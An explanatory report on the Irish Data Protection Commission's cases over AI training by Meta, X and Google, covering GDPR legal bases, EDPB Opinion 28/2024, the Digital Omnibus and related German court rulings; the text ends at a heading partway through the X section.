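# Irish Data Protection Commission cases on AI training by Meta, X and Google

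## How EU privacy law applies to AI training and who enforces it

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), decides first whether Meta, X and Google may train artificial intelligence on what several hundred million Europeans write and post. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It assigns cross-border cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for all three companies is Ireland.

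Since 2024 the DPC has handled three prominent cases on AI training. Meta paused a plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024 and went ahead in May 2025. The DPC took X to the High Court in Dublin over its chatbot Grok, and later opened a formal inquiry. Google faces an inquiry into the risk assessment for its language model PaLM 2. All three cases fall under the same law, much of which was unsettled when they began.

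### Why training on posts needs a legal basis

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of "personal data", both of which are broad terms. The glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A Facebook post under a person's name is therefore personal data. Processing means doing something with that information, such as collecting, storing, altering or using it. To train a language model on Facebook posts, a company copies them into a dataset, filters them, and uses them to adjust the model's numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Each of these steps is processing. Making a post public changes little, because the GDPR has no general exemption for public information.

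Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. For a social network that wants to train on its users' posts, the realistic options are consent and legitimate interests. The law ranks neither above the other, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. A company that relies on consent can train only on the data of users who agree, while one that relies on legitimate interests includes users by default. If a user objects under Article 21, the company must stop using that person's data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

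Processing some posts requires more than an Article 6 basis. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data (health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters) unless one of a few exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that if a company collects sensitive and other data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition. Taken literally, this is a serious problem for anyone training AI on social media, because any collection of a billion posts will include some that reveal a person's health or religion.

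### How a cross-border case runs

The procedure for companies with users in many countries goes by the name of the one-stop shop. The regulator of the main establishment is the lead authority. Any other national regulator whose residents the processing substantially affects is a concerned authority, which for Facebook or Google means practically all of them. Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out the steps:

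1. The lead authority investigates, shares relevant information with the concerned authorities and sends them a draft decision.
2. The concerned authorities have four weeks to lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection". If none does, the draft binds them all and the lead authority adopts it.
3. If one objects, the lead authority may accept the objection and circulate a revised draft, which opens another two weeks for objections.
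4. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB. Under Article 65 the Board has a month, or two in a complex case, to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority. If it cannot, a simple majority suffices in the following two weeks, and the chair breaks a tie.
5. The lead authority issues its final decision within a month, on the basis of the Board's ruling.

A case can end without a vote in the Board. The DPC's inquiry into TikTok's transfers of user data to China ended in April 2025 with the agreement of the other regulators and a fine of €530 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*.

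All these deadlines run from the draft decision. Article 60 requires the lead authority to produce one "without delay" but sets no deadline. Until it does, the other regulators have nothing to object to, and ordinarily they cannot rule on the same cross-border processing themselves.

Article 66 allows an exception to this. In exceptional circumstances, a concerned authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may immediately impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or urgent binding decision to make them final. Any regulator can also ask the EDPB to step in if the matter is urgent and the competent regulator has failed to act. The EDPB adopts its opinion or decision within two weeks, by simple majority. An Italian or German regulator that disagreed with the Irish regulator could therefore temporarily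 halt a company's training on local residents' data, but it would need the support of other EDPB members for a lasting or EU-wide ban.

### Supervision and statutory inquiries

The DPC first chooses whether to deal with a company through supervision or through a statutory inquiry, and only an inquiry leads to a decision.

Supervision is voluntary. A company brings its plans to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), whose staff examine them and recommend changes, which the company may or may not make. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, the DPC calls this a quasi-regulatory sandbox and argues that it catches risks before a product reaches the European market. This is an advantage because a model is much easier to change before training than after. But supervision ends without a ruling, so there is no draft decision. The Article 60 deadlines therefore never start, and the concerned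 authorities have no formal opportunity to object, even if the DPC consults them informally.

A statutory inquiry by the Data Protection Commission (DPC), under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, can lead to findings, orders and fines. In a cross-border case, the DPC's draft decision goes through the steps above. The DPC concluded four large-scale inquiries in 2025 and imposed about €531 million in fines, nearly all of it on TikTok. It handled Meta's paused plan through supervision but opened inquiries into X and Google. The DPC can also ask the High Court for an urgent order under section 134 of the 2018 Act, as it did against X.

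### The ChatGPT task force and its wider successor

The one-stop shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. A company without one has no lead authority, and every national regulator may act on its own. OpenAI was in that position when ChatGPT spread across Europe in early 2023, and remained in it until February 2024.

National regulators therefore responded to ChatGPT separately. Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023) reports that Italy's regulator acted on its own in March 2023, Germany's data protection commissioner said that Germany could follow, and Spain announced a preliminary investigation. Spain's regulator had also asked the EDPB to take up the matter, Gizmodo reported. On 13 April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force to help national authorities cooperate and exchange information on their ChatGPT cases, in place of the coordination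 that a lead authority would have provided.

The task force published a report on 23 May 2024, and the EDPB later built several of its points into Opinion 28/2024. The task force said regulators should assess the stages of processing separately, so a legal basis for one stage does not automatically cover the next. For sensitive data, it said a company needs an Article 9 exception in addition to its Article 6 basis. One such exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the task force warned that public access to the data does not prove this. This matters for scraping, the automated copying of web pages, because a scraper usually finds information about a person without knowing who put it there. Scrapers also rarely tell people that they hold their data. The GDPR exempts them from giving notice in some cases, such as when it would take disproportionate effort,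 but the EDPB, citing the task force, said the exemption applies strictly when all its conditions are met. The task force did not decide whether OpenAI's own scraping was lawful, since national investigations were still running.

On 11 February 2025, after Italy had urgently blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the EDPB announced that its ChatGPT task force would now cover AI enforcement generally. It also said it would set up a quick response team to coordinate national regulators on urgent and sensitive matters (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI companies see EU data protection authorities set up AI enforcement task*). An EDPB spokesperson said several authorities had by then begun action over DeepSeek (Insurance Journal, 2025, *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says*).

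Despite its name, the AI enforcement task force cannot open an inquiry, demand documents, fine anyone or overrule a lead authority. The GDPR gives the powers to investigate, issue orders and fine to the national authorities, and the power to settle their disputes to the Board as a whole. A task force can only share information and work out a common position. It is also less needed for Meta, X and Google than it was for OpenAI, because these companies have a lead authority, which Article 60 already obliges to cooperate with the other authorities. In the foreword to the *Annual Report 2025*, the Data Protection Commission's commissioners describe their work on AI training that year as close cooperation with peer authorities, in the DPC's role as lead authority. They do not mention the task force in the foreword, so it is unclear from their account whether it played any part in the three Irish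 cases.

### Opinion 28/2024

The most important common guidance is an opinion that the EDPB issued at the DPC's request. Article 64(2) of the GDPR lets any national regulator ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter of general application. The DPC did so on 4 September 2024, less than three months after Meta's pause, explaining that national regulators had no harmonised position on AI models. It asked when a model counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests to develop a model and then to deploy it, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The EDPB adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024, using almost all of the fourteen weeks available. The opinion offers general considerations, of which regulators should take "utmost account" when they investigate particular models, but does not decide any case.

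#### When a model is anonymous

A trained model stores weights, not a list of posts. The GDPR continues to apply to the model after training only if those weights contain personal data. In that case, it applies to every later use of the model, and people keep their rights to object and to have their data erased.

The Board declined to treat trained models as anonymous by default. It reasoned that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that researchers have shown people can sometimes extract it. They can work out whether a given person's record was in the training set (membership inference), reconstruct training data from the model (model inversion), or come across it by accident in a conversation. Some models cannot count as anonymous at all, such as one that a developer has tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice.

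For other models, the EDPB set a two-part test. The likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. The regulator must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model open to the public therefore needs tougher testing than one that only employees can access.

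The company must prove the claim with records of how it chose and filtered its sources, which privacy techniques it used in training and how the model performed when tested against attacks. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2). This standard is demanding for a large language model, and it is vague because the Board did not quantify "insignificant".

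#### The three-step test for legitimate interests

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass three steps, and the EDPB went through each with AI in mind.

The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real rather than speculative. This requirement is relatively easy to meet. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify, as can improving the detection of fraud or security threats.

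The processing must then be necessary for that interest. The regulator asks whether it will serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. If the company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. The amount of data also matters, so a company that takes every post should be able to explain why a smaller set would not have been enough.

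Most of the argument is about the last step, where the regulator weighs the company's interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The factors the Board named include how revealing the data are, how many people the processing affects, whether they include children, and what might happen to them if what the model has learned is leaked or misused. The Board gave special weight to what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on the source of the data. Someone who posts publicly on a platform may expect something different from someone whom a stranger mentioned on a forum, who may not know that the information is online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make people reasonably expect it. The Board also cited *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, in which the Court doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's very large-scale use of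 personal data, particularly where the user is a child.

If the balance tips against the company, it can try to tip it back with mitigating measures. The EDPB's examples include:

- leaving a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights;
- offering an opt-out before training starts, with no need to give reasons;
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
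- respecting websites' signals that they do not want scrapers.

Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigation. An opt-out counts only to the extent that it goes beyond the Article 21 right to object, which depends on a person's "particular situation".

The test leaves regulators enough discretion that two authorities could apply it carefully to the same training plan and disagree. For the big platforms, the DPC makes the first judgment.

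#### What unlawful training means for the finished model

Regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary limit on processing, or an order to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB distinguished cases by what the model retains and who uses it.

| Situation after unlawful training | Consequence for later use |
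|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the same company uses it | Regulators decide case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the earlier breach weighs in the balance |
| The model retains personal data and another company uses it | The second company should have checked that the model did not come from unlawful processing, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
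| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not affect it. It still applies to any new personal data that users supply |

The last row makes anonymity very valuable. A company that trained a model unlawfully can still be fined for the training, but if it can prove that the model contains no personal data, the breach should not prevent it from using the model. National law may add restrictions, and the Board pointed to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

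#### What the Board left out

The Opinion gave the DPC a method for judging legitimate interests but left some of the hardest questions in the DPC's own cases unanswered. The EDPB listed subjects that the Opinion does not analyse. It recalled the Court's strict ruling on bulk datasets with sensitive items, but did not explain how a company training on social media posts could comply with it. It did not analyse compatible purposes, meaning whether a company may train AI on posts that it collected years earlier to run a social network. It also left out automated decision-making, data protection by design, and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing and the subject of the Google inquiry.

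### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital legislation. One amendment would add an Article 88c to the GDPR so that companies could rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems under certain conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Another would narrow the definition of personal data.

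In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the AI clause. Opinion 28/2024 had already accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that, if legislators kept the clause, the two bodies wanted more transparency and more clarity on the balancing assessment and the right to object.

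The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the clause and then restored it. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated that as final. The Cypriot Presidency's text of 21 May also omitted the clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Ireland took over the rotating presidency in July. By September, a leaked Irish draft had restored the clause as Article 88bis, and ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). On 21 October, the Council adopted a negotiating position that included the clause. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but the German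 objections it describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would write into law a practice that companies already follow on disputed legal grounds. On this reading, the balancing test would survive because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test, and the right to object would apply to all AI processing. The privacy group noyb sees a far more drastic change, which its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called "digital expropriation". Its statement *AI* (23 October 2026) argues that the text presumes that the company's interest prevails, and that the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties.

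noyb has a point about the safeguards, since Article 21 already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interests. Its larger claim is harder to square with the reference to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. Still, a regulator told by statute that AI training can rest on legitimate interests would probably find it harder to conclude that a particular company's training cannot.

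The change for sensitive data could matter more in practice. According to KIberblick, the Council's text would allow special category data in training sets if their presence is incidental and residual, but companies could not collect them on purpose. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This would relax the rule in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* on a point that Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse. The Council did not accept the Commission's new definition of personal data and kept the existing one, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

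None of this was law in late November 2026, so the DPC still has to judge Meta, X and Google under the GDPR as it stands. The Council, Parliament and Commission must agree on a common text, and those talks cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl reported was due in February 2027. The proposal is also unpopular among the people who would have to apply it. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent, according to Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*.

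## Meta: the 2024 pause and the 2025 start of training

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model, Llama, on posts that adults in the EU and EEA had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Before training began on 27 May 2025, Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request, the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024, and the DPC reviewed a second version of the plan. The DPC handled the plan through supervision and has not ruled on whether the training is lawful.

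### The pause of June 2024

Meta gave users about four weeks' notice of a new privacy policy taking effect on 26 June 2024. Users who did not want Meta to train AI on their posts had to fill in an objection form. The DPC seemed content at first. Around the end of May, it told reporters that Meta had delayed the launch after enquiries from the DPC "which have been addressed", according to Euronews' *Meta faces complaints in 11 countries over data use for AI* (2024).

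On 6 June noyb filed complaints with the regulators of Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. The complaints alleged breaches of at least ten GDPR articles (noyb, 2024). The group argued that the Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interests for advertising, so Meta could hardly rely on them for something as broad as "AI technology". Regulators assess legitimate interests separately for each purpose, which weakens this argument. A more concrete complaint was that users had to log in to see the objection form and give personal reasons for objecting.

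noyb's most serious point concerned special category data. Meta had previously said, according to noyb, that it could not tell such data apart from the rest. Under the Court's rule on bulk datasets in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, that admission could bring the whole training set under the Article 9 prohibition.

The group asked all eleven regulators to halt the plan through the Article 66 urgency procedure. The EDPB had already issued two urgent binding decisions concerning Meta, in 2021 and 2023, so the threat was credible. Norway's regulator had also written on 4 June that the legality of Meta's approach was "doubtful". On 14 June, before any regulator had imposed an urgent ban, Meta agreed to the DPC's request to pause and said publicly that it was disappointed.

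The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) attributes the pause to concerns that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised after reviewing the plan, and does not mention the complaints. But about two weeks before the pause, the DPC had described its enquiries as addressed, and the main change in those two weeks was outside pressure. Supervision was probably only part of the reason for the pause. Still, the DPC did not have to go to court. Kelly and O'Shea contrast this with the case of X, which the DPC took to court two months later.

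### Which data were in scope

noyb read the 2024 privacy policy as covering nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, public or not, including the contents of dormant accounts. The only exception it found was for chats between individuals. Meta answered on 10 June 2024 that it would use public content only and would not train Llama on content from minors, as Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, recounts. Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, is one of the plan's most detailed critics.

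The training that went ahead in 2025 covered adults' public posts and comments, including photos and their captions. It excluded private posts and, with one exception, private messages with friends and family. Meta said on its information page in September 2025 that it could use such messages if anyone in the chat shared them with its AI tools, so one person in a group chat could bring in other people's messages without their knowledge. Meta also trained on what people typed to its AI tools, unless they objected.

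The exclusion of minors has gaps as well. It depends on the age a user gave when opening the account, and Pesch points out that children who gave a false age count as adults. A child can also appear in a parent's public photo.

### The restart and what the safeguards do

Meta sent the DPC updated documents in February 2025, two months after the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024. The DPC collected feedback from the other regulators and made recommendations. Meta announced its training plan on 14 April, and on 21 May the DPC published a list of the changes Meta had made.

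These changes help users with accounts the most. They do little for people without accounts who appear in somebody else's photo, or for people whose illness or religion another person mentions.

| Change | A user | A non-user pictured in a post | Someone whose special category data appears in a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices to all users in 2024 and 2025 | Learns of the training and how to object | Receives nothing | Learns of it only with an account |
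| Easier objection form, in the apps and across Europe, open for over a year | Can keep posts from their own account out | Cannot object to another person's post | Can exclude what they posted, but not what others posted about them |
| Longer notice, with guidance on making all posts private | Can withdraw old posts from training | Depends on the person who posted | Can hide their own posts only |
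| De-identification, filtered datasets and output filters | Makes it less likely that the model reveals personal details | The main protection available | Might remove some sensitive details, depending on what the filters look for |
| Updated risk, legitimate interests and compatibility assessments | No direct effect | No direct effect, though Meta should weigh the risk to non-users | No direct effect, though Meta should explain how it meets Article 9 |

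The objection form is limited in scope. Pesch found that Meta gave people no way to object to the use of their personal data in posts from other people's accounts, whether or not they had an account themselves. Nobody could object to the use of posts by institutions, such as sports clubs or schools. Meta itself told users that it might still train on information about them after they had objected, if it appeared in someone else's public post or caption.

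Non-users' protection therefore depends almost entirely on the technical measures, which the DPC named in half a line without saying how well they worked. An email address is easier to de-identify than a face. Output filters are also limited because they block what a chatbot would otherwise write but don't change the model's weights. Meta has let outsiders download many of its models, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it without Meta's filters. Researchers have extracted training data from earlier versions of Llama.

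The compatibility assessment covers the use of old posts for a new purpose, an issue that Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse. The DPC recorded that Meta had updated the assessment but did not say whether it found Meta's reasoning convincing.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not call the training lawful in its May 2025 statement, though many readers thought it had. It later wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* that, as with all its engagements, it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for generative AI training. It kept open the option of using further powers.

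LinkedIn went through the same process in 2025 before it began training its own models in November. It agreed to use less data, from a shorter period, and to filter out potentially sensitive material such as posts in trade union groups. The DPC did not approve that plan either but, unlike in Meta's case, it said that the company's changes made further intervention unnecessary for the time being.

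### The report that Meta owes the DPC

The DPC also required Meta to report on whether its safeguards were working, the only announced check on the technical measures after training began. In May 2025 the DPC expected the report that October. In the *Annual Report 2025* it no longer gave a date and wrote that the report was due once Meta had completed a training run with European data.

The change has a sensible reason, since Meta can test how much a model has memorised only once the model is finished. But the new deadline depends on Meta's own schedule. By early December 2026, eighteen months after training started, there was no public sign that the report had arrived.

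Meta delivered such a report quickly for another project. In March 2025 the company began using facial recognition in the EU to detect scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. It delivered its report on that system in August, and the DPC passed it on to other EDPB members.

### noyb's letter and the Cologne ruling

Within weeks of the restart, on 14 May 2025, noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and said it was considering a European class action. Interactive Investor reported that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, disputed the claim that the training was necessary, arguing that other companies built better models without social network data. Meta itself had launched its chatbot in the EU that March, saying it had not trained the chatbot on European users' data.

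Meta's stated aim was a model that reflects European languages, culture and history, though a chatbot can function without doing this well. Whether Meta needed the public posts of every adult who did not object is a harder question. It soon came before a German court.

On 12 May, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court heard the case for six hours on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

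#### Legitimate interests

The court accepted Meta's economic interest in developing and marketing a conversational assistant, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling in Consumer Advice Center NRW* reports that the court also accepted that the training required large amounts of data, and found that Meta's interest outweighed those of users once the safeguards were taken into account.

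When weighing the interests, the judges divided posts by date. Users who posted after 26 June 2024, when Meta first planned to start training, could reasonably expect Meta to use their public posts for AI. Those who posted earlier could not have known, but they could still object or make their posts private, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

The argument about later posts is reasonable for users who received the notices. For earlier posts, the court had to rely on the opt-out, which does not help people who appear in posts from accounts they do not control.

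#### Special category data

Verbraucherzentrale NRW argued that the training set would include health data and that Meta could not use such data without explicit consent. The court recognised that public posts might contain special category data and data about minors, but still found for Meta. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* called this result open to criticism.

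According to Pesch, the Cologne judges reasoned that the purpose of Article 9 did not require them to apply its stricter conditions here. Pesch objects that legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9, so a balancing test cannot replace one. This objection looks right on the text of the law. The ruling is also difficult to reconcile with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. However, if Article 9 applies as strictly as that judgment suggests, hardly anyone could train a general language model on public text in the EU. The Cologne judges avoided that consequence by narrowing a rule that the legislators had written without such an exception.

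#### The Digital Markets Act

The case also raised a question under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that forbids the largest online platforms to combine personal data from different core services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. PPC Land's *AI training exemption saves Meta from DMA data combination penalties* reports that the court did not consider this a prohibited combination, because Meta was putting partly de-identified fragments into an unstructured collection. The judges read the ban as covering only the deliberate linking of data about the same user, for example to build an advertising profile.

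Pesch objects that the law is also meant to stop dominant platforms from using their data to gain an advantage over competitors, which a company can do without building profiles. The judges had apparently held the same view at first. At the hearing, they said that the plan would clearly breach the ban and suggested that Meta wait two or three months or begin with one platform. Meta refused, and the next day the judges ruled that the plan would not breach the ban.

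This account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of whom was working on the consumer organisation's side. The official minutes run to three pages and do not record the discussion. Judges may change their minds after a hearing.

#### What weight the ruling carries

The court ruled after a preliminary and summary examination, and its decision does not bind other courts. Meta's supporters still give it considerable weight. The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the reasoning convincing and noted that it agreed with the assessment of European regulators, including the DPC. heise's *Urgent decision* also reported that the ruling was in line with the DPC's view.

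The DPC had not given a view on lawfulness. The one-page statement it published the night before the hearing cited no provision of the GDPR. According to Pesch's sources, the judges said at the hearing that they would probably have to agree with the DPC's assessment. In the judgment, they noted that the DPC had not prohibited the training so far and was first monitoring its effects. The court thus appears to have drawn some reassurance from the DPC's position, although the DPC later denied having approved anything.

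Pesch finds the timing of the statement suspicious, but it could be innocent, since training was due to start six days later and users needed to know how to object.

### Hamburg and Schleswig

Meta has its German office in Hamburg, so the city's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, gave evidence in Cologne. In July 2024 his authority had published a paper arguing that language models do not contain personal data. According to Pesch's sources, he abandoned that position at the hearing, expressed serious concerns about Meta's training and announced an urgency procedure to stop it in Germany. heise reported that he considered training on posts from after mid-2024 legally possible. Both reports can be true if his concern was mainly about older posts.

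Fuchs dropped the procedure on 27 May, the day training began, citing the Cologne judgment and the need for a consistent European position. Without the EDPB's support, an urgent ban would have been only temporary, and he would have had to defend it against the Cologne higher regional court's recent ruling. No other attempt to use Article 66 against the restart became public at the time.

SOMI, a Dutch foundation, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025 to stop the training, which was already under way. The court dismissed the application on 12 August for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of the plan since Meta announced it on 14 April and had waited too long. Pesch considers this mistaken because SOMI was challenging the actual training, not the plan. She adds that Meta's privacy policy had changed in the meantime and now mentioned data from third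 parties. Meta told the court that it did not use data from its partners to train Llama.

The Schleswig judges did not reach the question of whether the training was lawful. The Cologne judges did, but only provisionally.

### Supervision as a method

In June 2025 the DPC entered its AI work for an international privacy award, describing that work as "a blueprint" for other regulators. By then it had made 97 recommendations to companies including Meta, Google, Apple and OpenAI, according to the Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025).

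The Data Protection Commission (DPC) made the case at greater length in its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with about 180 AI products and services, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The Data Protection Commission (2026) credits the engagements with significant improvements in companies' legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and protection of children. The work has grown quickly. In *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, Linkomies reports that Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, said in May 2026 that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies and other organisations.

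These figures measure activity, and the DPC is judging its own work. The Meta case is better evidence because the changes are public. Before training started, users had a working objection form, a second round of notices and more time to decide. An inquiry ending in a fine years later could not have given them that. The DPC applies the same reasoning to transparency. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC told companies that informing people after processing has begun cannot make up for failing to inform them beforehand.

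Critics object more to the lack of a ruling than to the recommendations. In 2024, noyb accused the DPC of making a "deal" with Meta. It recalled an earlier arrangement over advertising that ended in a €395 million fine after the EDPB overruled the DPC. Pesch describes the DPC as friendly to the companies it regulates. She calls its approach "wait and see" and thinks this is indefensible when the risks of language models are so poorly understood.

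The DPC answers the charge of a private deal by saying that it did not act alone. It asked the EDPB for Opinion 28/2024 and collected other regulators' comments on Meta's plan, so companies knew that its advice reflected "an agreed and harmonised approach across Europe". This is a fairly good answer, but it overstates how far the regulators agreed. Opinion 28/2024 did not settle the hardest questions about sensitive data, and the Hamburg commissioner was apparently ready to act against Meta the day after the DPC published its list of improvements. He could not object formally to the DPC's assessment because supervision produces no draft decision.

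The DPC also says it is ready to use stronger powers. One of its commissioners said in April 2026 that it can review whether companies apply the legitimate interests balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). It has not published the result of any such review of Meta. People at the Cologne hearing understood that the DPC might open proceedings against Meta from October 2025, but none of the new inquiries it announced that year concerned Meta's AI training.

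The best recent argument for supervision came on 4 December 2026. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents could reach through users' accounts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the DPC told them this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The DPC therefore stopped a serious intrusion before it happened by taking a clear legal position, which it never did on Meta's use of public posts.

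The DPC did not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether Meta was among them or whether the commitments cover messages that someone in a chat shares with Meta's AI tools. Such commitments are also weaker than the undertaking X gave to the High Court, because the DPC would have to open an inquiry or go to court itself if a company broke its commitment.

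## X: the High Court case over Grok and the inquiry that followed

On 7 May 2024, five weeks before Meta paused its own plan, X began training its AI model Grok on Europeans' public posts without telling its users. In August the DPC took X to the High Court, where the company promised to stop using those posts but denied breaking the law. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether the training was lawful. No court or regulator has yet ruled on that question.

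### Training before the opt-out

In September 2023, X revised its privacy policy to say that it might use the information it collects to train AI models. According to noyb's account of the first public hearing, X had been consulting the DPC since that month under Article 36 of the GDPR. That article requires a company to consult its regulator before it starts processing that its DPIA rates as high-risk, if it cannot reduce the risk itself. The consultation was still open when X started training in May, and noyb inferred from the exchanges in court that X had not told the DPC it was starting.

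X relied on legitimate interests, so it included users by default. Anyone who disagreed had to switch off a setting by hand, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024). The setting covered people's conversations with Grok as well as their posts, but it was not available for the first ten weeks of training. X began rolling it out on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training*, and it did not reach everyone at once. noyb reported that the setting first appeared only in the browser version, seven steps into the menus, and that X blamed problems with the rollout on unspecified technical issues. Many users seem to have learned of the training from another user's post that went viral on 26 July.

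The DPC argued that X's safeguards were missing when the processing began and were still not enough to comply with the GDPR, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A user who unticked the box in the new setting in late July could keep future posts out of training, but this did not remove older posts from a model already trained on them. In Opinion 28/2024, four months later, the EDPB likewise listed an opt-out as a mitigating measure where the company offers it before training starts.

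The DPC asked X to stop using the data, or at least to defer the next version of Grok, which was due in August. X refused both requests, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*. Meta had agreed to a similar request in June.

### Section 134 of the Data Protection Act

A large DPC inquiry usually takes years. In a cross-border case, the DPC normally waits until the end, after the other regulators have seen a draft decision, to order a company to stop processing data. Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 gives it a way to stop the processing sooner.

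In the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), the section sets a low threshold for going to court. The DPC must consider that there is an urgent need to act to protect people's rights until it can take further steps under data protection law, but it need not have found a breach. The High Court may then make any order it considers appropriate, including one to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing or to stop transfers of the data outside the EU. The order can last for a fixed period or until a particular event, presumably including the end of an inquiry. By contrast, another regulator's provisional measures under Article 66 can last three months at most.

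The DPC must normally give the company notice of its application. If it thinks the processing must stop immediately, it can apply without notice, using a sworn statement. The court may then make an interim order lasting up to seven working days, which takes effect as soon as the company learns of it.

The DPC had never used this power before August 2024, and no lead authority in the EU had taken comparable action, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The first use mattered because supervision depends on companies' cooperation, and until then a company that rejected the DPC's advice on AI training could reasonably have expected nothing worse than a long inquiry.

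The ordinary route can be much slower, as in the DPC's case against TikTok. In April 2025, after a full inquiry, the DPC ordered TikTok to suspend its transfers of user data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok appealed, and in November the High Court paused the order until it could hear the appeal, the DPC reported. X, by contrast, agreed to stop the disputed data processing two days after the DPC first appeared in court.

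### From the first hearing to the strike-out

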